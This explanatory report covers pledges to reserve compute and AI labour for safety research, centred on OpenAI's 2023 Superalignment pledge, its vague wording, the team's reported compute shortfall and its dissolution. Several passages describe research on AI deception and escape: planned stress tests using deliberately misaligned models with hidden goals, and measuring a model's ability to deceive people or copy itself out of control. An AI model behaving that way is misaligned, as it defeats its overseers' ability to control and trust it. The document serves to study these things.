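# Promises to reserve AI compute and AI labour for safety research, and whether they can be made binding

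## What does it mean to reserve compute and AI labour for safety?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, depend on compute, which in practice means time on specialised chips in data centres. A compute pledge is a promise to reserve a stated amount or share of compute for safety research. The best-known example dates from July 2023, when OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured up to then. Safety research is work intended to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing. AI systems now do part of this research, so a developer can also promise their labour, which uses compute whenever a model runs.

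### Three uses for the same chips

A frontier developer uses its compute for inference (running finished models for customers), capability research (training stronger models and running the experiments that lead to them) and safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) expresses the limit on compute as x + s + i = 1, where x, s and i are the shares that go to capability research, safety research and inference. If s rises by one percentage point, x and i together must fall by one point.

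An AI company can buy more chips over several years, but not over a few months. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before it uses the capacity, and pays more per unit for anything it needs at short notice. It can easily move the chips it already has from one job to another, and describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". A manager can therefore quickly give chips to a safety team or take them back.

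Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, shows unusually clearly how one developer divides its compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of that and free access to Claude for perhaps 7 percent more, which leaves about two thirds for training, research and the company's own use of its models. OpenAI put a smaller share into research, dividing its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

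These accounts don't list safety separately. The closest figure is one Anthropic released in September 2026. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that about 6 percent of the company's research compute went to safety in a sample week in July. The rest of a research budget goes mostly to exploration. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. So a safety team that asks for chips competes mainly with other teams' experiments, and a research company always has more experiments to run.

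### Takeoff

The case for reserving chips for safety research rests largely on the expectation that AI research will speed up. If it continued at a steady pace, dividing the chips would be an ordinary budgeting matter. Takeoff is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and capability rises quickly, from roughly expert level to far beyond it. Much of AI research is software engineering, so a model that writes good software shortens the work of building its successor, which in turn shortens the work of building the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term recursive self-improvement for the end point of this process, where a system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable.

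Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, "leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. That month, the company had about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) working on its main internal platform at any one time, and about 5,300 staff. All these figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

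How quickly a takeoff would go is guesswork, but Gan (2026) works through one scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. It starts from an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that going from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outdoes top human experts at virtually every cognitive task would take about eighteen months at full speed. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, and that the last model does research ten times as fast as the first on the same chips. Research at the end then runs about 28 times as fast as at the beginning (ten times the square root of eight). On the same formula, the first half of the gain in capability takes about fifteen months and the second half about three. "Half" is defined only on the scenario's own scale of capability, and nobody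 has measured the inputs. But in any strong version of the loop, capability rises slowly for a good while and then very steeply.

That shape explains why people who expect a takeoff want safety research to grow along with capability research. Someone has to find, understand and fix a fault in one model before the next inherits it. The time for doing so shrinks from months to weeks, so a safety staff working at a constant human pace would fall further behind each month. The faults also matter more, since a more capable system that pursues the wrong goals is better able to escape control. The Decoder reported that Anthropic worries rare cases of misalignment could compound, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

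AI labour could close the gap, since it speeds up both kinds of research. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing what they found. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap on the task in about 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or some $22 per agent-hour. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. This was one task with a score to aim at, which safety questions often lack. Still, if agents can do a fair part of the work, the amount of safety research a developer gets depends more on how many agents it assigns to it than on how many people it hires. Automating research does not itself determine how many agents work on safety. In *Measuring AI R&D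 Automation*, the blogger astrangeattractor asks whether safety research would keep pace with dangerous capabilities once AI does the research, and answers that we do not yet know.

### Why promise in advance?

A developer that accepts all this could wait until takeoff begins to move chips to safety work, but the move becomes more expensive the longer the developer waits.

Part of the pressure comes from customers. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic took in about $1.14 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving them, and a year later about $6.80. These are averages, and the next customer might well pay less. But Anthropic also reports that demand exceeds the compute it has, so it could probably sell the compute it uses for safety research.

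The rest of the pressure comes from rivals. If recursive self-improvement works, a chip used for capability research produces more progress each month of a takeoff than it did the month before, so a company loses more and more ground by diverting chips to safety. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that it will slow its research only if the whole industry does. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful. The pressure to put every chip into capability or revenue is therefore likely to be greatest in the same few months when safety work is most urgent. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the climb, and that half takes about three months.

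Companies sometimes resist this pressure. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while it was struggling to meet demand, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. But a company that chooses to delay once can choose not to the next time, and an advance promise is meant to remove some of that discretion. The company makes the promise while it would still lose little by giving up the reserved chips, and employees, directors and the public can later hold it to a specific amount. A developer also has a practical reason to commit early, because it contracts for chips years ahead and has to plan capacity for a large safety programme when it places its orders.

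A company that promises early does not know whether it is reserving the right amount. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, as Gan points out, and a share that looks generous now may turn out to be wasteful or far too small. One answer is to make the promise conditional. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes that policymakers specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks, and set thresholds for them. Incentives would push a developer that crosses a threshold to move resources out of that research and into customer service or into work that makes automated research safer. A conditional promise requires nothing until the condition is met, but the company must then fulfil it all at once, when it is under the most pressure. Either kind of promise leaves that pressure in place, and a company that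 made one freely can usually break it.

### Four kinds of promise

Developers can promise four different things, and the differences matter because compute grows so quickly. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of promise | Example | If the developer's compute quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| A share of compute | "Ten percent of the compute we use each year will go to safety research." | The safety compute quadruples as well. |
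| A fixed amount of compute | "The safety team will have 10,000 chips until 2028." | The team keeps its chips, and its share falls to a quarter of what it was. |
| A sum of money | "We will spend $100 million on safety research." | The sum stays the same; what it buys depends on the price of chips and staff. |
| A share of AI labour | "A quarter of our research agents' working hours will go to safety problems." | Safety labour grows with the number of agents, which may outpace compute or lag behind it. |

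A developer's compute can grow by much more than a factor of four. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew roughly seventeenfold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip) at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million. If a developer on that path had reserved a fifth of its initial chips for safety and kept that number fixed, safety's share would have fallen to a little over 1 percent by the end. A promise worded as a percentage can have the same effect. Twenty percent of the compute secured by a certain date is a fixed amount, however much the developer adds later.

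A fixed sum of money also shrinks relative to a company's compute spending. A hundred million dollars would have been about 4 percent of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2025 and about 1 percent in the first half of 2026. Money still has advantages, since it shows up in accounts and can go to universities and independent groups that own few chips. Inside a company that rations compute, it may be worth less than it appears, because a team with a budget but no chip allocation cannot run its experiments.

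A share of AI labour is the newest of the four and the hardest to measure. One could count agents' hours, the text they produce or the compute they use, and get three different shares. In the July week when safety used 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute, it used 12 percent of the compute behind research that AI carried out. Agents also need compute to run the experiments they design, so a company could keep a promise of agents' hours and still hold back safety research by denying it that compute.

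### What a promise has to specify

To tell whether a developer has kept a promise to reserve a share of its compute or AI labour for safety, we need to know, among other things, what the share is measured against (the base) and what counts as safety work. OpenAI's base was the compute it had secured by mid-2023. Yoshua Bengio and other prominent AI researchers, as Gan notes, have instead asked for at least a third of AI research budgets, a base that grows with the budgets. The choice of base also changes the percentage. If about two thirds of Anthropic's compute goes to research, then 6 percent of its research compute is only about 4 percent of its total compute. Deciding what counts as safety work is difficult because some research makes models both safer and more capable. Anthropic counted work that advanced the two equally as capability research, and for that reason called its 6 percent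 figure conservative. A company that counted the same work as safety research would report a higher figure.

The period over which a promised share is measured affects when safety research gets its compute. Suppose a developer's compute doubles every six months, and it promises safety 20 percent of all the compute it will use over four years. About 75 percent of that compute arrives in the fourth year and only about 1 percent in the first. The developer could give safety nothing for three years, then about 27 percent of its compute in the fourth, and still keep its promise. If a takeoff began in the third year, that compute would come too late. Setting a minimum share for each quarter would prevent this delay.

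It also matters who receives the compute. If a company promises it to a named team, that team has a reason to complain when the chips don't arrive. A promise to "safety" in general lets the company count work it would have done anyway, such as filtering harmful requests to a commercial product, while research on controlling future systems goes short. The recipient also needs some power to keep the compute. Ring-fencing means putting it under separate control, so that a manager who is short of chips for a product launch cannot borrow the safety team's.

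Finally, someone has to check that the promise is kept. Anthropic plans its compute as one total and does not track it by workload, and its 6 percent figure came from best-effort labels on a single week's work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute. The company also says it will bring in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with access to its systems and staff, to monitor such figures.

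## What exactly did OpenAI promise in 2023?

OpenAI announced its pledge on 5 July 2023 in a blog post, *Introducing Superalignment*, by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. They thought superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade and might even cause human extinction. OpenAI said it had no way to control such a system. Developers aligned their models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The method works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones, and OpenAI expected them to lose that ability as the models improved.

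The company therefore formed a new team, Superalignment, with the goal of solving the "core technical challenges" of aligning superintelligence in four years, by mid-2027. Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. Leike told the podcast host Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that it had about 20 people, might have 30 by the end of the year, and would probably not grow beyond a hundred. Other teams, with perhaps hundreds of people in total, continued to align the models behind products such as ChatGPT.

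### What the compute was for

The team could stay small because it planned for AI systems to do most of the work. It aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system able to do alignment research at about the level of a human, and then run it on a vast scale. Leike wanted to automate 99 or even 99.9 percent of the tasks, which he thought could multiply the team's output by a hundred or a thousand. He said hiring people is slow, whereas with AI "all you need to do is buy more GPUs", the chips that run the models.

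An automated researcher is of little use if nobody can trust it, so OpenAI proposed to align this one system first, in three steps.

The team would begin with a training method that still works when the task is too hard for a human to judge. One approach, scalable oversight, gives the human judge an AI assistant. For example, a person would struggle to find every bug in a long program, but can fairly easily check a suspicious line that the assistant points out. People would still see only a fraction of what the system did, so the team also wanted to know how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. To study this, the team split existing sets of problems by whether a small model could solve them, then looked for ways to make a large model do well on the whole set.

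The next step was validation, which meant checking whether the training had worked. The team planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. In an early attempt, OpenAI had GPT-4 explain what individual neurons in the older, much smaller GPT-2 responded to, and used a language model to score the explanations. Leike admitted that most of them were not very good, but the method could run on every neuron in GPT-2, and he hoped it would improve with more compute.

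Finally, the team would stress-test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its checks caught them. Any hidden goal they were given had to be harmless. Leike's example was a model that secretly tries to run a particular command that does nothing.

Leike also gave Filan a rough timetable. By mid-2025 the team should know which techniques to use, and by mid-2026 it should have mostly finished the automated researcher, leaving a year to use it on superintelligence. On this schedule the team would need most of its compute late, because running thousands of automated researchers takes far more chips than inventing methods, and in 2023 Leike did not think any existing method was ready to run at scale.

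### Two wordings

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in the same post. In the opening paragraph, it said it was starting a team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute.

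In both places, the one-fifth share is of the compute OpenAI had "secured". Leike told Filan that this covered everything OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had ordered. OpenAI published neither figure, so no outsider could work out how much compute a fifth of the total was.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI was promising chips or chip-time. A fifth of the chips, reserved for four years, provides four times as much computing as a fifth of one year's chip-time spread over the same period. The opening paragraph sets four years for solving the problem but no period for the compute. The longer wording gives the compute four years but doesn't say how much the team should get each year. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article, Kahn (2024) cites a source who said nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2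 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

It was also unclear who would receive the compute. Leike told Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that it was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", though someone who read only the opening paragraph would probably take "this effort" to mean the new team. He said the team might invent a method, and a group that was better at scaling things up might then use much of the compute. That is a sensible way to organise research, but it makes the promise harder to check. OpenAI expected other teams to help with everything from new methods to deployment, and a product team that used an alignment method on a commercial model could claim that its chips counted. OpenAI did describe safety work on current models as additional to the new team's work, which suggests that it should not count. But it gave no rule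 for cases in between, such as aligning the next commercial model, which Leike regarded as a useful test of the team's methods.

OpenAI also did not say who would allocate the compute, keep a record of it or settle disputes. Leike told Filan that if the team missed its research goal, "we have to tell the public". OpenAI made no such promise about the compute. According to Kahn, the team got its compute through the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

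### What a fifth comes to

The readings imply very different amounts of compute. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023, all of it already running, and that its total triples each year. A unit is a fixed number of chips. The table shows how many units would go to alignment each year, with their share of the company's total in brackets.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
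|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the original compute, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 (2%) |
| 5 percent of the original compute, every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| 1 percent for three years, then the rest | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| For contrast: 20 percent of all compute | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 (20%) |

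The most generous of the three readings that Kahn's source described would give alignment 2 percent of the company's compute over the four years, and the other two would each give it half a percent. A fifth of all the compute OpenAI went on to use would have been ten times the most generous amount and forty times the others.

The team's own plan called for most of its compute near the end, so back-loading is not necessarily a trick. But it makes the promise almost impossible to enforce before the deadline. If the team receives 1 percent a year until mid-2026, OpenAI's managers can always reply that the rest is coming. Even when the rest arrives, it is a small part of the compute the company then has.

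OpenAI has since published figures that can replace the assumed tripling. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), put its compute at 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Power roughly tripled each year, as in the example, but computing capacity grew faster because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI, allowing for this, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024. On its estimates, the seventeenfold growth already mentioned was roughly a quadrupling each year.

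A fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 was about 20,600 chips. Had that number stayed constant, it would have been 5.3 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and a little over 1 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that point to OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupling again in 2026, which would cut the share to about 0.3 percent.

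These percentages are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025, and the power figures probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. The bigger unknown is how much compute OpenAI had on order in July 2023. Leike counted those orders, so the base could have been well above what OpenAI had running that December. Even on the generous assumption that the orders covered everything OpenAI would be running at the end of 2024, a fifth would be about 77,000 chips. That is 4.4 percent of the total at the end of 2025 and about 1 percent at the end of 2026, so the orders would have delayed the decline by about a year.

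OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, but the four years run until July 2027. OpenAI could still keep the pledge on its loosest reading, which is a fifth of one year's chip-time, available to any team at any point in the period. With the December 2023 figure as the base, OpenAI's end-2025 capacity could supply the whole amount in a little over four days. Under the generous assumption about orders, it would take about sixteen days.

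### How people heard it

Several public accounts described a larger promise than OpenAI had made. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The entrepreneur Liron Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, wrote that the company would dedicate 20 percent of its compute resources to the team, omitting both the cut-off date and the other teams. Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project "over 20%" of its computational resources. An article in the South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include everything the company bought until 2027.

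Some outlets were more careful. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* referred to "today's secured computing power", and AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) kept OpenAI's longer wording. Leike used both versions in his announcement thread on Twitter. He first described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's "compute to date", but a few posts later he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount". He called it the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total. That may well have been true in 2023, when the field was tiny, but he gave no figures.

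When Filan asked why the number was 20 percent, and not 5 or 80, Leike said that OpenAI wanted a share large enough to show that it was serious, but that with a much larger one people could reasonably doubt whether the company could still train frontier models. So OpenAI chose the share by judging what it could credibly spare. The team did not yet know how much compute it needed, and Leike thought it might be much less than a fifth or a lot more.

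In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured so far, not a fifth of its future compute. He still called the amount "far in excess of anyone's expectations", but he doubted the plan. He argued that an AI able to do alignment research at human level would be a general intelligence and just as able to do capability research, so OpenAI would have to build something dangerous before it had the means to make it safe. He also expected errors to build up as each system aligned its successor, and thought that the stress tests would mostly catch the kinds of misalignment their designers had already imagined.

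Leike had answers to some of this. He told Filan that developers could measure how good a model was at deceiving people or copying itself out of the company's control, and compare that with how useful it was for alignment research. He hoped to find a model that was useful before it was dangerous, though he called this an empirical question. He also expected that if automation helped alignment and capability researchers equally, alignment would gain more because its community was much smaller.

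That last argument has a weakness. A small field gains most from automation when a shortage of people holds it back. Once AI systems do most of the work in both alignment and capability research, chips matter more than staff. OpenAI had promised alignment a fixed quantity of chips while leaving capability research free to grow.

One of Wiblin's listeners raised nearly the same objection, asking whether OpenAI might be increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than its investment in alignment. Leike did not dispute that alignment's share could shrink. He said the pledge should be compared with earlier spending on alignment, which it would raise by "a lot more" than a factor of three, and that nobody had forced OpenAI to make it. If the team used up its fifth and had a good plan for more, he was "pretty confident" that it could make a strong case. When Filan asked whether the company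 would keep to the same proportion as it acquired new chips, Leike answered that "it depends how things go". Any compute beyond the original fifth would have to come from the people who also supplied chips to OpenAI's products and its next models.

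## What did the Superalignment team receive, and why was it dissolved?

OpenAI never set aside even the original fifth. About half a dozen unnamed people who knew the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that the team depended on the company's quarterly compute budget. Between budgets, researchers could request "flex" compute, which was extra chips for projects that had come up since the last round.

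The team made such requests repeatedly, and executives routinely turned them down, even though the team's total allocation never came near 20 percent. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those who decided on them. A team member similarly told TechCrunch, in an account excerpted by OODA Loop, that OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute, which kept the team from doing its work.

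Quarterly budgets are a poor way to deliver a four-year promise. They suit most research, because managers can't predict which experiments will look best in a few months and regular reviews let them move chips to whatever is working. But the Superalignment team had to compete for its compute again every three months, against groups that could show results sooner. A product group could point to a launch, and a group training the next model could point to its test scores, while the Superalignment team was studying systems that didn't exist yet.

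### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted to dismiss Altman and gave him the news. The staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, and OpenAI rehired Altman within days. Sutskever and several other directors then left the board.

Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024 but never returned to work. According to some press reports, he was still leading the team remotely. Kahn's sources denied this, saying he had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it after Thanksgiving. Leike therefore had to argue for compute by himself, and the sources thought only Sutskever had enough influence in the company to succeed.

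Leike and Altman were already at odds that winter. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz describe one exchange in an April 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman wanted to raise five to seven trillion dollars for a chip venture, which many of his employees had not known about. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that he had "looped in" the safety teams. Leike messaged him, urging him not to falsely suggest that the effort had approval.

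Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's shortage of compute got worse after the failed dismissal. Another said that the shortage had troubled the team from the start, when Sutskever was still chief scientist and a director. Both accounts can be true, but if the second is, the failed dismissal can't be the original cause of the shortage.

### What the team produced

The team's best-known work was a December 2023 paper on what its researchers called weak-to-strong generalisation. It addressed how people could train systems more able than themselves. Nobody could test this directly at the time, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones.

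A large model usually did better than its teacher, rather than merely copying the teacher's mistakes. When GPT-4 learned from a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, with the training adjusted to let it favour its own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks. That was still below what GPT-4 could do when it learned from correct labels. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the kind of judgement developers rely on when they align commercial models.

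The paper's experiments showed that a strong model trained by a weaker one can outperform its teacher. They did not involve a deceptive model. Kahn's description of the paper as a weaker model successfully controlling a stronger one is broader than what the experiments tested.

OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants that month for outside researchers working on the alignment of superhuman systems, but these did not ease the team's own compute shortage. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, which the article doesn't describe.

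### The resignations of May 2024

In mid-May 2024, a day after OpenAI released GPT-4o, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was "both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI uses the term AGI for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

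Leike resigned the same week and was much less polite about the company. On 17 May he wrote on X that he had disagreed with its leaders about core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should put far more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including security, monitoring and alignment, but wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

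The same day, OpenAI confirmed that the team would no longer exist as a separate unit. It told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). The company told the roughly 25 remaining members that they would be reassigned. Earlier that week the team had seemed likely to continue, and the forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* named John Schulman, another cofounder, as the apparent new leader of the work.

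OpenAI gave Axios a slightly different chronology, reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). It said the integration had begun "weeks ago", which would put it before either resignation. If so, the two departures did not cause it, and it may have been one of the things Leike and his managers disagreed about, though neither he nor the company said so.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X, thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing models under development, with a tight loop between tests and improvements, over theories about how to make much stronger models safe. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* called the statement lengthy but vague. The parts of the statement that Kahn quotes do not address the compute pledge, and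 OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

### How strong is the evidence?

Kahn's sources all said the team never had anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but they didn't say how much it had. Two years later, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that its share was between one and two percent of the company's compute. One researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

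Four people agreeing on so narrow a range is good evidence, and their figure fits what Kahn heard in 2024. But the team had only about 25 members when it ended, so some people may have spoken to both publications, and the two groups can't be counted as ten separate witnesses. The person who spoke to TechCrunch may also be among them. Farrow and Marantz had internal documents for much of their article, but they attribute the compute figure to people's accounts. An allocation record would settle the matter, and OpenAI must have one, since it reassessed the budget every quarter.

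The reporters gave Altman a chance to respond. In an interview about the article, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said they had spoken to more than a hundred people close to Altman, and to Altman himself more than a dozen times, counting the final fact-checking. In the article's passage about compute, OpenAI disputes only the researchers' belief that it kept better hardware for profitable work. The passage records no denial of the one to two percent figure.

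Unhappy former employees can exaggerate, but these also had a strong reason to keep quiet. OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that the clause existed. Anyone who broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, and staff had heard that anyone who refused to sign could lose it too. Some of Kahn's sources said they feared losing equity or their jobs, which explains why the evidence is anonymous and probably means that fewer people spoke than could have. After Vox reported on the terms, Altman said that he had been unaware of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that he was "genuinely embarrassed".

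Leike spoke under his own name, and he was in the best position to know because he led the team and dealt with the executives who refused its requests. However, his public statement is milder than the anonymous accounts. He wrote that the team "sometimes" struggled for compute and gave no figures, and his complaint about priorities covered much more than compute.

There is strong evidence that OpenAI fell far short of 20 percent while the team existed, and that executives refused requests for more compute. The one to two percent figure is credible but approximate. The claim about the oldest cluster comes from one person, and the claim that better chips went to profitable work is based on what researchers believed.

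### Was OpenAI keeping the pledge on any reading?

The promised 20 percent and the one to two percent reported by The New Yorker's sources are shares of different totals, so comparing them directly overstates the shortfall. The promise was based on the company's compute as of July 2023. The sources gave a share of its growing compute while the team was working, which would be a larger share of the July 2023 total.

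Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100 chips in July 2023 and averaged a little under 100,000 over the team's ten months, assuming its compute grew steadily. One to two percent of that average is about 1,000 to 2,000 chips.

The table compares this with what the team should have had in its first year under the three readings Kahn's source described. The smaller base includes only the chips running in July 2023. The larger also includes orders, on the generous assumption that they covered everything OpenAI was running by the end of 2024.

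| Reading of the pledge | Chips due in the first year, smaller base | Chips due in the first year, larger base |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | about 10,000 | about 77,000 |
| 5 percent every year | about 2,600 | about 19,000 |
| 1 or 2 percent a year at first, and the bulk in the fourth year | 500 to 1,000 | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| For comparison: what the team had, on the New Yorker's figures | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 |

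On the first reading, OpenAI delivered between a tenth and a fifth of what it owed, even with the smaller base. On the second, it delivered between about 40 and 75 percent. On the third, it was on schedule only if the base excluded the chips on order. Leike said the base included them, which would put OpenAI behind on every reading.

The real amount may be lower than the table suggests. If the New Yorker's sources were counting chips, and the team had the oldest ones, its share of the company's computing capacity was smaller than its share of the chips. The amount would also be lower if the sources meant a share of research compute alone, excluding the chips that served customers. An error in the growth rate could raise or lower the amount.

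The team did not need a fifth of OpenAI's chips in its first year, because its plan put the heavy use of compute near the end. Even 1,000 chips would come to about 40 for each of its 25 members, a lot by the standards of a university laboratory. So a small allocation in the first year was compatible with a sincere promise. The executives' refusals are harder to excuse, because the team was asking for far less than the promised fifth, for experiments it wanted to run at the time.

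OpenAI could have answered the criticism by saying that most of the compute was scheduled for later, but none of the accounts has an executive telling the team this. According to the New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

### Why the chips did not come

Murati's reported remark is the most revealing explanation, and it is hard to reconcile with Leike's account of 20 percent as a share OpenAI could credibly spare. OpenAI could have afforded the promised compute, which The New Yorker valued at potentially more than a billion dollars. A billion dollars spread evenly over four years is $250 million a year, or about 5 percent of OpenAI's estimated spending on research compute in 2024.

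Murati may have had a different amount in mind. Handing over a fifth of the company's chips in the autumn of 2023 would have been severely disruptive, and handing over a fifth of everything it acquired later would have cost far more than a billion dollars. If she understood the pledge in one of those ways, her remark makes sense, and the executives and the public had misread the pledge in the same direction. In that case, though, someone could have proposed a schedule that the company found realistic. Her words come from the New Yorker's account of a private exchange, and she did not respond to Kahn's questions in 2024.

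Kahn's source blamed the lack of an agreed measure, which explains why the team could not win the argument. With no agreed number of chips, it could only ask for compute as a favour, like any other group, and managers could weigh each request against whatever else was urgent that week. But the missing measure does not explain why managers kept refusing. An executive who wanted to honour the promise could have approved the flex requests without settling what the 20 percent meant.

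Losing Sutskever explains more, especially the decline after November. When the attempt to dismiss Altman, which he had supported, failed, the team lost its most powerful advocate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left the company in April 2024, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that the three directors most concerned with AGI safety also lost their seats, and that afterwards "there was no turning back". But if the shortage began at the outset, as one person told Kahn, the loss of Sutskever cannot explain all of it, because it would have begun while he was still on the board.

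Commercial demand was probably a major reason the team didn't get the compute it had asked for. Its researchers believed that the best hardware went to work that earned money, and Leike complained about "shiny products". OpenAI denies the claim about hardware. Even if the denial is correct, the team also had to compete with capability research. On 28 May, eleven days after Leike's statement, OpenAI revealed that it was training its "next frontier model" (Fortune, 2024). Such training runs use thousands of chips for months, and managers rarely want to interrupt them. It is unclear from the sources which projects received the compute the team had requested, so we cannot tell whether serving customers or training the next model took more of it.

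Leike himself gave the most cynical explanation, telling the New Yorker that the announcement "was a pretty effective retention tool." The article says that Altman had earlier talked of endowing a prize, but in the spring of 2023 he began to argue for a team inside the company. OpenAI had long recruited researchers by presenting itself as the company that took the dangers of AI seriously, and a public promise of this size gave people who cared about them a reason to stay.

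Leike was describing the effect of the promise, and his remark does not prove that Altman intended to break it, but it does point to an incentive problem. A company benefits from such an announcement as soon as its staff believe it. Delivering the chips costs money every quarter and brings little extra goodwill, at least until people notice that the chips aren't arriving. At OpenAI they noticed within ten months, and several resigned. thezvi is angry that OpenAI proposed the promise itself, people acted on it, and when they asked for the promised compute, the company told them the promise had never been realistic.

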